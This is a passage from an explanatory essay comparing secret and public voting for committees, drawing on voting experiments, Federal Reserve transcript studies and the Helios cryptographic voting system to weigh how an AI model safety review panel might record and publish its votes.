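Suppose that red means releasing an AI model and blue means holding it back, and that panels vote on 200 models, half of them dangerous and half safe. At the error rates in the experiment, secret panels would release about 28 dangerous models and hold back 26 safe ones, while fully public panels would release about 16 and hold back 51. Openness would prevent about 12 dangerous releases but cause 25 more mistaken refusals, so it is worth having if a dangerous release does more than about twice as much harm as a mistaken refusal. Fehrler and Hughes's formula for this break-even point gives a similar ratio, about 2.2.

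The public committees were cautious only because red needed both votes. A serious accident could do far more than twice as much harm as a delayed product, so publishing votes seems better when both members must approve a release. If a release went ahead unless both members objected, the same reluctance to change one's mind would let dangerous models through more often.

A panel can also be cautious while still using what its members know. A secret pair could share their information honestly and refuse a release whenever both are poorly informed and their clues conflict. With the experiment's parameters, they would wrongly approve 11.4% of dangerous models, the same as the prediction for a fully public pair, but wrongly refuse only 39.2% of safe models, compared with 56.1% for the public pair. Members in the theoretical model don't behave this way, because they care only about their ratings,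 and observers would give less credit for a correct refusal if pairs refused whenever they were in doubt. Reviewers who care about safety for its own sake might do it.

Fehrler and Hughes noted that their finding is the opposite of Levy's, in which secrecy favours the status quo. The models differ in several ways, including whether members can talk before they vote, so the voting rule alone does not determine the direction in which publication will shift a panel's decisions. The effect also depends on whether members know how good their own information is. In an earlier model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, members can talk but do not know their own ability, so they have no reason to stick to an opening opinion, and openness does at least as well as secrecy.

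### Members with a stake in the outcome

*Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) studies members who have a favourite outcome, unlike the Zurich committee members, who had no reason to prefer red or blue. In the model, members care about making the right decision, getting their favourite outcome and appearing competent. Some know the right answer and the rest know nothing about it. The committee decides by simple majority, and members may abstain. The secret vote is anonymous, so outsiders see the total but not how each member voted.

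Publishing votes improves the behaviour of competent but biased members, because voting against the evidence would damage their reputations. It worsens the behaviour of uninformed members. They would often do best to abstain and leave the decision to better-informed colleagues, but they vote anyway because abstaining publicly would reveal their ignorance.

These needless votes can make a committee's decisions less accurate. Suppose each member of a committee of three has an even chance of knowing the answer and is equally likely to favour either outcome. If uninformed members abstain, the committee is right 93.75% of the time, since it fails only when all three are uninformed and the random tie-break picks the wrong outcome. If uninformed members vote for their favourites, it is right 84.4% of the time. If informed members also vote for their favourites, it is right 50% of the time.

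Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested the model on 216 students in Bologna in late 2021, using committees of three and 30 paid rounds. A correct group decision earned each member 10 points. A decision that matched a member's assigned colour earned that member 1 extra point when the bias was small and 14 when it was large. A fixed bonus for voting correctly took the place of observers, and was 9 points under "public" voting and 1 point under "secret" voting. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a stronger reward for voting correctly, on the assumption that publicity provides one.

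| Share of correct decisions | Secret voting | Public voting |
|---|---|---|
| Small bias, all rounds | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Small bias, last five rounds | 88.9% | 76.9% |
| Large bias, all rounds | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| Large bias, last five rounds | 64.8% | 83.3% |

Public voting clearly did better when biases were large. The evidence for secret voting when biases are small is weaker, because the difference over all rounds was not statistically significant and secret voting did better only in the last five. Still, individual students behaved much as the theory predicted. When biases were small, 50.4% of uninformed students abstained under secret voting, compared with 21.6% under public voting. When biases were large, students who knew that their favourite colour was wrong voted for the right one 79.3% of the time in public and 40.8% in secret.

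An earlier version of the experiment paid no bonus for a correct secret vote, and only 21.9% of the students in this last position voted for the right colour. The gap between the two versions is large for a bonus of one point, which was worth one cent, but the designs also differed in other ways.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma suggested public voting for committees whose members have strong ideological or selfish motives, such as congressional committees, and secret voting for committees of experts whose biases differ little. They also considered hiding the vote total and revealing only the decision. Uninformed members would then have more reason to abstain, because their reputations would depend on whether the group got the decision right, but biased members would feel freer to follow their biases.

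Their analysis assumes that members cannot prove how they voted. If they could, those who voted correctly would do so, and the ballot would in effect become public.

### How far the results apply to AI safety panels

An AI safety panel could fall under either half of that advice. Its members are technical experts, but some may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Shareholders gain from a favourable decision no matter who votes for it, so publishing votes gives them a reason not to vote against the evidence, much as in the Bologna experiment. A member who wants a job, however, gains from letting the developer see a friendly vote, which publication makes possible. Mattozzi and Nakaguma cited earlier theoretical work in which public voting made committees more vulnerable to special interests, but their own experiment did not include anyone who could watch the votes and offer members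 a job. A panel therefore needs to know its members' interests before it chooses a voting method, even if it tells the public only how many members have them.

In both experiments the students learned the correct answer after every vote, whereas an AI panel may never learn it. Nobody finds out what would have happened if the panel had released a model it held back, and any harm from a model it approves may take years to appear. Prat found that conformity is more tempting when consequences are not visible, because only the fear of failure deters it, and concluded that officials should not reveal an action before its consequences can be seen. More than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some short-term secrecy while a decision is still in progress. An AI panel could apply this by publishing individual votes a year after a release, but the delay would help only if it was clear by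 then who had been right.

*Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) models committees whose members do not learn which answer was right and may judge one another by whether they agree. Competent members are more likely to reach the same conclusion, so agreement improves members' standing and disagreement damages it. This gives them a strong reason to prepare, especially in a large committee. But if one answer seems much more likely from the start, they may say what everyone expects instead of what they think. A secret ballot would not prevent this, because it happens in the discussion before the vote. Collecting anonymous written opinions before the committee meets might work better.

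Concern for reputation does not always distort decisions as much as theory predicts. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) reports an experiment in which evaluators rated two-member committees without conclusive evidence about who was right. Some members earned money only from the project they were deciding on, while others also earned money from their ratings. Members who were also paid for their ratings were no more likely than the others to approve a risky project despite conflicting evidence, although theory predicted they would be, because approval made them look more able.

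The evaluators also learned considerably more about members' abilities when they could read statements of how confident the members were in their decision. This is a reason for a panel that keeps its votes secret to publish some explanation of its decisions.

The small payments make it hard to estimate how large these effects would be on real panels. The Bologna students took home €9.75 on average, including €5 for turning up, so each round was worth about 16 cents. A job at a frontier developer is worth vastly more, which could make the distortions larger. On the other hand, the Zurich voters gained nothing directly from a correct decision, while a safety reviewer may dread approving a model that causes a disaster, which could make the distortions smaller. Real panels also usually have more than two members. Fehrler and Hughes expected members of larger committees to behave the same way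 but make mistakes at different rates.

Neither the Zurich nor the Bologna experiment could measure the discipline effect, because the students received their information without having to work for it, whereas an AI reviewer may have to read hundreds of pages of test results. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (Gersbach and Hahn, 2012) showed in a model that members put in more effort when their work is visible, which makes correct decisions more likely. Career concerns may also do more good than harm in practice. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found that at the US Federal Reserve, the benefits of members wanting to appear competent and unbiased outweighed the distortions from conformity.

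## The Federal Reserve after its meeting transcripts became public

In October 1993, most members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of meetings they had thought were private. From then on, they expected outsiders to read what they said. Researchers have compared meetings before and after this discovery. Unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, these members had to put effort into gathering their information, so the comparison can show whether publicity made them prepare more as well as whether it made them conform.

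### The discovery

The Federal Open Market Committee is part of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It has 19 members and usually meets eight times a year. Seven are governors based in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other 12 are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, appointed by their banks' directors. All 19 take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time: the governors, the New York president and four other regional presidents in rotation.

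Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, then transcribed the discussions and kept the transcripts. Members believed that the tapes were the only full record and that staff later recorded over them. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) traces this practice to 1976, when the committee stopped producing its detailed meeting records while a law student was suing to see them. The chairman, Arthur Burns, thought the Fed might one day have to produce such records again, so he told staff to keep the transcripts. Later, nobody would authorise destroying them, partly because of the scandal over President Nixon's tapes. The Fed consistently denied in lawsuits between 1975 and 1987 that any tapes or transcripts existed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need 'Sunshine'*.

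By 1993 the Fed was under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House Banking Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1993) reported that his committee was considering a bill that would force the Fed to release a videotape and verbatim transcript of each meeting within 60 days. Before a hearing that October, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told members on a conference call about the files. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, objected that the rules were "different from what people have proceeded on" for about 15 years.

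The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended this policy to future meetings.

### Measuring the discussions

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) treats the discovery as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that divides people or periods much as an experiment would. The members had not chosen the change, and few had expected it. The main analysis covers the four years before the discovery and the four years after it, and includes the 19 members who were serving at the time.

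Each meeting had two main parts. In the economic discussion, members described the state of the economy, using material they had gathered over several weeks. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. Hansen and colleagues expected extra effort to show mainly in the economic discussion, and conformity to show mainly in the policy discussion, where members could agree or disagree with Greenspan's proposal.

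The researchers counted how many words, statements, questions and numbers each member used. They studied content with a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It produced 40 topics, such as inflation and trade, and estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each one. The researchers used these shares to calculate how narrow a member's range of topics was and how closely the member's mix of topics matched the committee's average.

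The economist Ellen Meade had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded who disagreed with Greenspan's proposals. Hansen and colleagues identified the topics that tended to accompany disagreement and used them to estimate how likely each member was to be agreeing with him.

After the discovery, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members gave longer speeches and replied to one another less. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

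However, a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the economy also changed over those eight years. In addition, staff lightly edited the transcripts for readability from 1994, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, and this may have removed some short interruptions.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders already know roughly how able a veteran is, so one more transcript should do little to change their opinion. It can affect a newcomer's reputation more, so if career concerns caused the changes, newcomers should have changed more.

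This method is called difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. For each measure, such as the count of numbers, the calculation was:

measure = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + *a* × experience + *b* × experience × publication

Experience is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system, and publication is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on. The member's usual level accounts for personal habits, and the meeting's usual level accounts for anything that affected all members alike, such as a recession or the new editing. *b* measures how much the effect of one more year's experience changed once members expected publication.

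For numbers cited in the economic discussion, *b* was −0.21. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a newcomer therefore cited about 4.2 more numbers per meeting after publication than before (20 × 0.21). This relative increase is about half the pre-publication average of 8.3.

| Change among newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
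|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48%* | +78%* |
| Time spent on data | +24%* | +6% |
| Statements made | −6% | −34%* |
| Questions asked | −3% | −52%* |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% | +9%* |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5%* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In the economic discussion, newcomers used more data and covered topics that differed more from the committee's average, which suggests a discipline effect. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan, which suggests conformity.

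Both findings have weaknesses. Hansen and colleagues repeated the calculation on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990. Almost none of the false effects were statistically significant, as they had hoped. But the false effect on how many numbers members cited in the economic discussion was 47.5%, nearly the same as the real one. They attributed it to noise because it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance and the time spent on data moved the other way. Still, the size of the discipline effect is uncertain. Members who read from scripts may also cite more figures without studying the economy any harder.

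The evidence that newcomers conformed more than veterans depends on how one measures disagreement. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's direct record of who disagreed, instead of their own estimate based on topics, the difference was not statistically significant. The falls in questions and statements do not depend on that choice.

### Did newcomers have more influence?

More preparation should make a member's remarks more informative, and conformity should make them less so. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. They adapted the method Google used to rank web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more, so a member scored highly if other influential members took up their topics.

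Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the committee's next meeting rose by 0.8% to 5.5%, depending on the measure of similarity between speakers. Their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Influence on Greenspan mattered because the committee worked much like a group of advisers to him. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. They did not conclude that interest-rate decisions improved.

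The conclusion assumes that shared topics are a sign of useful information. But a newcomer who only became better at guessing what Greenspan wanted to discuss next would also seem more influential.

### Spoken disagreement and reasoned argument

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, put more weight on the costs in their earlier study of the same meetings. They found that members were less likely to challenge Greenspan's proposals after 1993, once they knew that others would read the transcripts, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

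The committee's formal votes provide a useful check. They were public both before and after 1993, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage found no such effect. But formal dissents did become much rarer in the same years, as the counts in Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, show:

| Voting members, 32 meetings in each period | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
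|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with Greenspan aloud | 48 | 27 |
| of these, governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissented in the formal vote | 35 | 13 |
| of these, governors | 16 | 2 |

Formal dissents fell by 63% and spoken disagreements by 44%. Something other than the transcripts must have discouraged dissenting votes, and it may also have discouraged spoken disagreement. Meade and Stasavage tried to separate its effect from that of the transcripts statistically, but with only one committee and one policy change, they could not rule out every other cause.

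Votes also show only part of the disagreement on a committee. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted. According to her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals 11.8% of the time and nonvoting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade suggested that members might dissent only when their preferred rate was far enough from the chairman's, perhaps because they thought frequent dissents would weaken the Fed.

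Woolley and Gardner, whose work Hansen and colleagues cite, instead measured the quality of argument by counting words that signal reasoning, such as those that introduce a premise or a conclusion. After allowing for other influences, they found that publishing the transcripts had no effect on how much reasoning members used. The chair made a large difference, and members used more reasoning when they disagreed more often and participated more equally.

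This result is compatible with members asking fewer questions and replying to each other less. A prepared speech can give many reasons, but members who read speeches to each other have less chance to find each other's mistakes.

### Governors' dissents, 1957 to 2026

From 1957 to 2013, governors cast 208 dissents and regional presidents cast 241, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Governors cast slightly more than half of the dissents before 1994, but only four of the 76 from then on.

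Governors have started to dissent again. Stephen Miran voted for a larger rate cut in October 2025, as Newsmax's *Rare Split Emerges as Fed Moves to Cut Rates* (2025) reported, and again in December, according to de Chazal's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026*. In April 2026 he wanted an immediate cut and was one of four dissenters, the most since 1992, according to Daily Sabah's *US Fed holds rates steady again, signals possible cuts amid rare dissent*. Another governor, Lisa Cook, voted for a rate increase in October 2026, as Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reported. Governors therefore dissented at least as often in about a year as in the two decades to 2013.

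Governors have dissented openly while the Fed continues to publish its transcripts, so publication alone does not prevent dissent. But a dissent is not always a sign of candour. Miran voted for lower rates, which President Trump had demanded, and Cook voted for higher rates while fighting Trump's attempt to fire her. Outsiders cannot tell from a count of dissents whether members were following the evidence, thinking of an audience outside the committee, or both.

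### Other explanations for the quiet years

Greenspan's growing authority probably explains part of the fall in dissents, since dissents also fell in meetings that the published transcripts don't cover. In those meetings, the governors vote among themselves on matters such as bank mergers, regulations and budgets. According to the Star Tribune, dissents in those votes fell from an average of 21 a year in 1986–1993 to five a year in 1994–1997, and then to none for ten years.

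Chairs before and after Greenspan were also powerful. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025), a summary of recent research, reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates has historically passed almost one-for-one into the final decision. A chair can also encourage argument. When three regional presidents dissented in July 2026, the current chair, Kevin Warsh, welcomed a "good family fight" and said that "messier" meetings lead to better policy, according to the Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents* (2026). But Miran's dissents began earlier, under Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell.

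Greenspan's authority might have affected newcomers more than veterans, which could also explain some of the difference that Hansen and colleagues found. They repeated the analysis without the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan, and the main results became stronger. This makes his personal influence over the governors a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern.

Calmer economic times are a weaker explanation. Swank and colleagues compared actual interest rates with the range given by several versions of a standard formula based on inflation and economic output. Rates were outside that range more often in 1994–1997 than in 1989–1992, so the later decisions do not seem to have been more routine. Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, found that the number of dissents rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment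 were high, but was otherwise unrelated to inflation or unemployment.

The debate may also have moved into private discussions. Swank and colleagues argued that when a committee has to publish its discussions, members will settle their differences in private beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that the governors had a franker exchange of views the day before the official meeting, without the regional presidents. This would help explain why governors' spoken disagreements fell by 71%, while those of voting presidents fell by 29%, from 31 to 22. Meyer joined after the change, so we cannot tell from his account whether these private discussions were less common before it.

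### What a delay buys

Todd found that several members thought a three-year delay would be enough. Greenspan and others preferred five years, mainly because they thought it was the longest the Fed could withhold the transcripts and still have the Justice Department's support if someone requested them under freedom-of-information law. The Fed did not base its choice on an estimate of how long a delay members needed to speak freely. Because it releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once, the wait can reach six years, as it did for the 2010 transcripts, published in January 2016.

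A five-year delay keeps plans that could move markets confidential and shields members from political pressure while a decision is still current. Gonzalez's proposed 60-day delay might not have done either. But a five-year delay does not remove career concerns, because members' careers usually last longer than that. The changes that Hansen and colleagues measured all happened with the five-year delay in place.

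The delay also weakens accountability. Regional presidents serve five-year terms, so outsiders cannot read what a president said during a term until it ends. The Fed partly makes up for this by announcing each decision immediately and publishing a summary of the discussion within weeks.

The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of publication while limiting conformity. Its interest-rate committee came to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. Since 2015 its policy has been to publish only the second day's transcript, eight years after the meeting. Hansen and colleagues approved of this arrangement because it gives members an incentive to prepare their statements well and still lets them test half-formed ideas in private.

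The Fed's five-year delay would be too long for most of an AI safety body's record. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released a successor seven weeks later. If a safety panel had discussed the decision to withhold Astra and followed the Fed's timetable, its transcript would appear in about January 2032, too late to help anyone judge the successor or decide whether to reappoint the panel's members.

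A panel could publish different parts of its record at different times. It could announce the decision, its reasons and the vote total immediately. Members could write their own assessments before meeting, and the panel could publish them under their names after a year, or earlier if the developer withdrew the model. Details that might help an attacker could stay secret for longer. The discussion could remain private, since newcomers at the Fed stopped asking questions in meetings after the transcripts became public.

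We can only guess how short the delay could be. Fed members went directly from expecting no publication to expecting it after five years, so their experience does not show whether they would have conformed more with a one-year delay. A panel could start with a longer delay and shorten it, applying each change only to future meetings. The Fed instead published remarks that members had made believing no outsider would ever read them, and several felt betrayed.

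## A verifiable secret ballot and the cryptographers' lost key

The members of the Fed's committee had relied on an assurance about their records that turned out to be wrong. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that depend less on such assurances, because no single organiser can read anyone's vote and any outsider can check the count. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for people who study encryption, elects its board with one of these systems, a free web-based one called Helios. In November 2025 it had to abandon an election because one person had lost a key.

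### How a secret vote can be checked

Ballot secrecy, as Keeler and Smyth (2026) define it in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, means that nobody learns how a voter voted, not even the organisers. A verifiable election lets voters check that the system has collected their ballots, and lets anyone check that the result matches the collected ballots. Either property is easy to achieve alone. If members signed their ballots, anyone could recount them, but the votes would not be secret. A computer that announced only the result might keep the votes secret, but nobody could check the result.

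A committee that meets in one room can use identical slips of paper and a box that everyone watches. Ben Adida released Helios in 2008 for groups that rarely or never meet. Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues, in *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting*, described a second version, which they built for a 2009 election at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. It works in four steps:

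1. Each voter's browser encrypts the vote with a public key, which can lock a vote but not unlock it.
2. Helios publishes a list of the encrypted votes, where voters can look for their own.
3. The software multiplies the encrypted votes together, which produces an encrypted total. Anyone can repeat this step.
4. The people who hold the secret key, called trustees, decrypt only the total and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

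### A count in small numbers

A panel of three can show how this works. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 128 (5 × 23 + 13) becomes 13. The secret key is 3, and the public key is 2³ = 8.

To encrypt a vote, the browser picks a random number *r* and publishes two numbers, 2^*r* and 2^*v* × 8^*r*, where *v* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that the members vote yes, no and yes:

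| Vote | Random number | 2^*r* | 2^*v* × 8^*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 4 | 2 × 64 = 128 → 13 |
| No | 4 | 16 | 1 × 4,096 → 2 |
| Yes | 3 | 8 | 2 × 512 = 1,024 → 12 |
| All three multiplied | | 4 × 16 × 8 = 512 → 6 | 13 × 2 × 12 = 312 → 13 |

The encrypted total is (6, 13). To decrypt it, the trustee raises 6 to the power of the secret key, 3, which gives 216, and 216 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The trustee then divides 13 by 9, which in remainder arithmetic means finding the number that gives 13 when multiplied by 9. That number is 4, because 9 × 4 is 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Since 4 is 2², there were two yes votes.

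The method works because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The 13 in the total combines 2 raised to the number of yes votes with a mask, 8⁹, built from the three random numbers (2 + 4 + 3 = 9). With the secret key, the trustee can calculate the mask for the total and remove it without opening any individual vote.

The random numbers also make the two yes votes look different, as (4, 13) and (8, 12). Without them, anyone could encrypt a yes and see which published votes matched.

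These numbers are far too small to be secure, because anyone could find the secret key by trying 2¹, 2² and 2³ until one gave 8. In place of 23, the Louvain election used a 2,048-bit prime number, about 617 digits long. Even that may not stay secure, because Keeler and Smyth note that quantum computers threaten this kind of encryption. Someone who kept a copy of the published list could then read old votes. The Louvain organisers listed voters under aliases, partly so that anyone who later broke the encryption would not know who had cast each vote.

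### Proofs, copies and checks

Because nobody decrypts individual votes, a dishonest member could set *v* to 5 and add five yes votes to the total. Helios therefore requires each ballot to include a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. This one shows that the vote is 0 or 1, but not which.

The trustee has to prove that the same secret power turns 2 into 8 and 6 into 9, without revealing that the power is 3. The trustee picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 6⁴, which leaves 8. The trustee then receives a challenge number, say 2, and answers with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Anyone can check that 2¹⁰ matches 16 × 8² (both leave 12) and that 6¹⁰ matches 8 × 9² (both leave 4). The answer doesn't reveal the 3 because the 4 is random and stays secret. In Helios, software calculates the challenge from the numbers already published,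 so the trustee cannot choose a convenient one.

Small groups face a further danger if one voter can copy another's encrypted ballot. Suppose Carla, on a panel of three, submits a copy of Ann's encrypted vote as her own. She cannot read it, but Ann's vote now counts twice and Ben's once, so the total reveals how each of them voted: 3 means both voted yes, 2 means only Ann did, 1 means only Ben did, and 0 means neither did. In *Attacking and fixing Helios*, Cortier and Smyth found a weakness of this kind in the second version of Helios and used it to break secrecy in a mock election. In *Results on a real life case study*, Cortier and Kremer (2012) presented a fix and a proof that the corrected version keeps votes secret.

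Voters must also be able to catch software that encrypts the wrong vote. In Adida's *Helios*, the software commits to an encrypted vote before the voter chooses whether to cast or test it. If the voter chooses to test it, the software reveals the random number it used, so that the voter can repeat the calculation, and then encrypts the vote again. However, a virus on the voter's computer could change the vote and falsify the checks made on that computer.

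At Louvain, about 30% of voters checked the public list. That is usually enough to detect cheating when 4,000 people vote, because changing the result would normally require altering many ballots. On a panel of five, altering one vote can reverse a 3–2 decision, and if members checked at the Louvain rate, the change would go unnoticed seven times in ten. Every member of a small panel therefore needs to check.

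### The lost key

The IACR's 2025 election was due to choose three directors and four officers, according to the IACR's election notice. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with a private key, and all three keys were needed to decrypt the result. On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their key, so nobody could decrypt the result. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

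The small example shows why one lost key was enough to prevent the total from being opened. Instead of one person holding the secret key 3, two trustees could hold 1 and 2. Their public keys, 2 and 4, multiply to 8, so members vote exactly as before. To open the total, one trustee calculates 6¹ = 6 and the other calculates 6², which leaves a remainder of 13. Multiplying 6 by 13 gives 78, which leaves a remainder of 9, the same mask as before. Neither trustee can remove the mask alone. If the second trustee loses the 2, the first could guess it in this example, but not in a real election.

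In 2009, Adida and colleagues considered a threshold system, in which some of the trustees are enough to decrypt the result. They required all the trustees instead because a threshold system was harder to build securely, and accepted that their choice was "slightly less robust". To guard against loss, the university had a notary keep backup keys. Backups bring back some of the original problem, since anyone who obtained all of them could read every vote.

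The IACR's failure did not reveal any votes or produce a false result. The public Helios page showed that two trustees had supplied their part of the decryption and one had not, so outsiders could confirm the explanation. But the association had to void the election and rerun it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. It also promised written instructions for trustees and a new rule that any two of the three keys would be enough.

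A straight line on a graph shows how such a rule can work. Let the secret key be the line's height at position 0. If the key is 3 and the line rises by 2 at each step, its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 7 and 9, and each trustee receives one of these numbers. Any two trustees can work out the line and therefore the key, but one trustee alone can't, because a line through a single point could start at any height. Real systems use remainders here too, and the trustees can decrypt a total without rebuilding the key.

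The new rule reduces the risk that a lost key will make an election fail, but it also makes it easier to break secrecy. Suppose each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing a key. The election fails 14.3% of the time if all three keys are necessary, but only 0.7% of the time if two are enough. Now suppose each trustee has an independent 5% chance of being willing to help read individual votes. The chance that enough trustees are willing is 1 in 8,000 if all three must take part, but about 1 in 138 if two are enough. The IACR had described the old rule as a way to stop two trustees from colluding, and the new rule gives up that protection.

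The choice of trustees therefore matters more. One of the three resigned, and the IACR replaced him with Michel Abdalla, its president, whose own post was among the seven up for election. An AI safety panel's own members would be poor trustees. If all five members held keys and any three keys could decrypt the ballots, the majority in a 3–2 decision could read the two dissenters' votes. Outsiders chosen by different organisations would be safer.

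Even independent trustees may offer less protection than calculated. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observed that trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly, usually run identical software, and often just press buttons when told to. A single flaw in that software could expose all their keys. At Louvain, experts created the keys on laptops that had no hard drives and whose wireless cards were disabled, but trustees without technical training still had to trust the experts.

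A panel of five could repeat a failed vote far more easily than the IACR, which had to ask its whole membership to vote again. But the panel's second vote might differ if its members had talked in the meantime. A delay would also matter if the developer could release its model unless the panel objected in time.

### What the total reveals

Encryption cannot hide what people can work out from a published total. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) distinguishes between public revelation, in which anyone can infer a vote from the results, and local revelation, in which a voter can infer someone else's vote by also using their own. It examined results from the 2020 US general election, with about 60 contests on the ballot. Reporting the results by precinct could have publicly revealed at least one vote cast by each of 19 voters, and locally revealed at least one cast by each of another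 56.

Vote totals often reveal how individuals voted on a small panel, which is rare in a general election. A 5–0 total reveals every member's vote to the public. From a 4–1 total, the dissenter can work out how everyone else voted, while each member of the majority learns only that one of the other four dissented.

Suppose that each of five members approves a model with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance of a single dissenter is 33%. In only about 8% of decisions does the total leave every member unsure how some of the others voted. Adding members helps, but slowly:

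| Members | Unanimous decisions | Decisions with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 9 | 39% | 39% |
| 15 | 21% | 34% |
| 25 | 7% | 20% |

Real panels would probably be unanimous more often than this, because members read the same test reports and discuss them before voting. But if the models were so borderline that each of five members had an even chance of approving, only 6% of decisions would be unanimous. Secrecy is therefore weakest in easy cases, where members need it less, though it also gives little protection to a lone objector to a popular release.

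Giving some members extra votes makes it easier to infer from the totals how people voted. At Louvain, votes from staff, students and other groups had different weights, and the rules forbade publishing each group's total. Suppose a professor's vote counted as 1,000 and a student's as 1, with fewer than 1,000 students voting. A candidate's total of 37,412 would mean 37 professors and 412 students. The real weights were more complicated, but Adida and colleagues found that the final totals would almost certainly have revealed how each group voted. They used approximate weights instead, which changed the totals by less than one part in 10,000 and left about 100,000 possible breakdowns for each candidate. A five-member panel cannot do the same, because even a small rounding error could change its decision.

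### Publishing less than the total

A five-member panel could publish only whether a motion passed. If three votes are enough, outsiders could not tell a 3–2 approval from a 5–0 approval, and a member who voted no would learn only that at least three of the other four voted yes. But the public would no longer know how close the panel came to refusing, which is one of the most useful things an anonymous vote can reveal. If the rules require unanimity, publishing only the result does not protect secrecy, because every approval reveals that all five members voted yes.

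Hiding the total also makes the result harder to check, since Helios proves a result by decrypting the total in public. Kryvos, a 2022 system cited in *Audit-or-Cast* (2026), is designed to let the public verify the result without seeing the full count. A simpler option is for the trustees to see the total and announce only whether the motion passed, but the public would then have to trust their announcement.

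Withholding only the unanimous totals would not work, because readers would soon realize that any total a panel withheld was unanimous.

A panel could also pool the votes from several decisions. After ten decisions, a panel of five might report 46 yes votes out of 50. Readers would know that members had sometimes objected, but not who had objected or to which models. A total of 50 yes votes would reveal how everyone voted, but at the 0.9 approval rate used above, the chance of that is only 0.5%.

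The drawback is that nobody could tell whether four members had opposed one dangerous release or one member had opposed four harmless ones. The figures would also arrive late, perhaps months after the model went on sale. The panel would have to publish at fixed intervals, because otherwise readers could subtract one running total from the next to recover the votes on a single decision.

### Proving a vote to a briber

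A secret ballot discourages bribery because the briber cannot tell whether a member voted as agreed. It loses much of this value if members can prove how they voted.

Helios makes such proof easy. In the small example, the first member's published vote is (4, 13). If she reveals her random number, 2, a briber can encrypt a yes with it and get (4, 13), whereas a no would give (4, 18). Adida included a button labelled "Coerce Me!" in the original Helios, which prepared an email with the proof, to make it clear that online voting is open to coercion. He intended the system for clubs, student governments and similar groups, where votes should be secret but bribes and threats are unlikely.

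An AI safety panel may not belong in that category, because a developer could lose a lot of money if the panel delays a release, and the developer would need to influence only a few people to prevent a delay.

Letting members vote again may help, because a member could vote as instructed while a briber watched and then change the vote in private. At Louvain, voters could replace their vote as often as they liked, and about 1% did so. However, Helios displayed the final encrypted vote, so a briber who had recorded the earlier one could notice the change. A briber could also wait until just before voting closes. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in Loki, a system meant to resist coercion, and argues that protection against such late pressure needs secrets agreed in advance.

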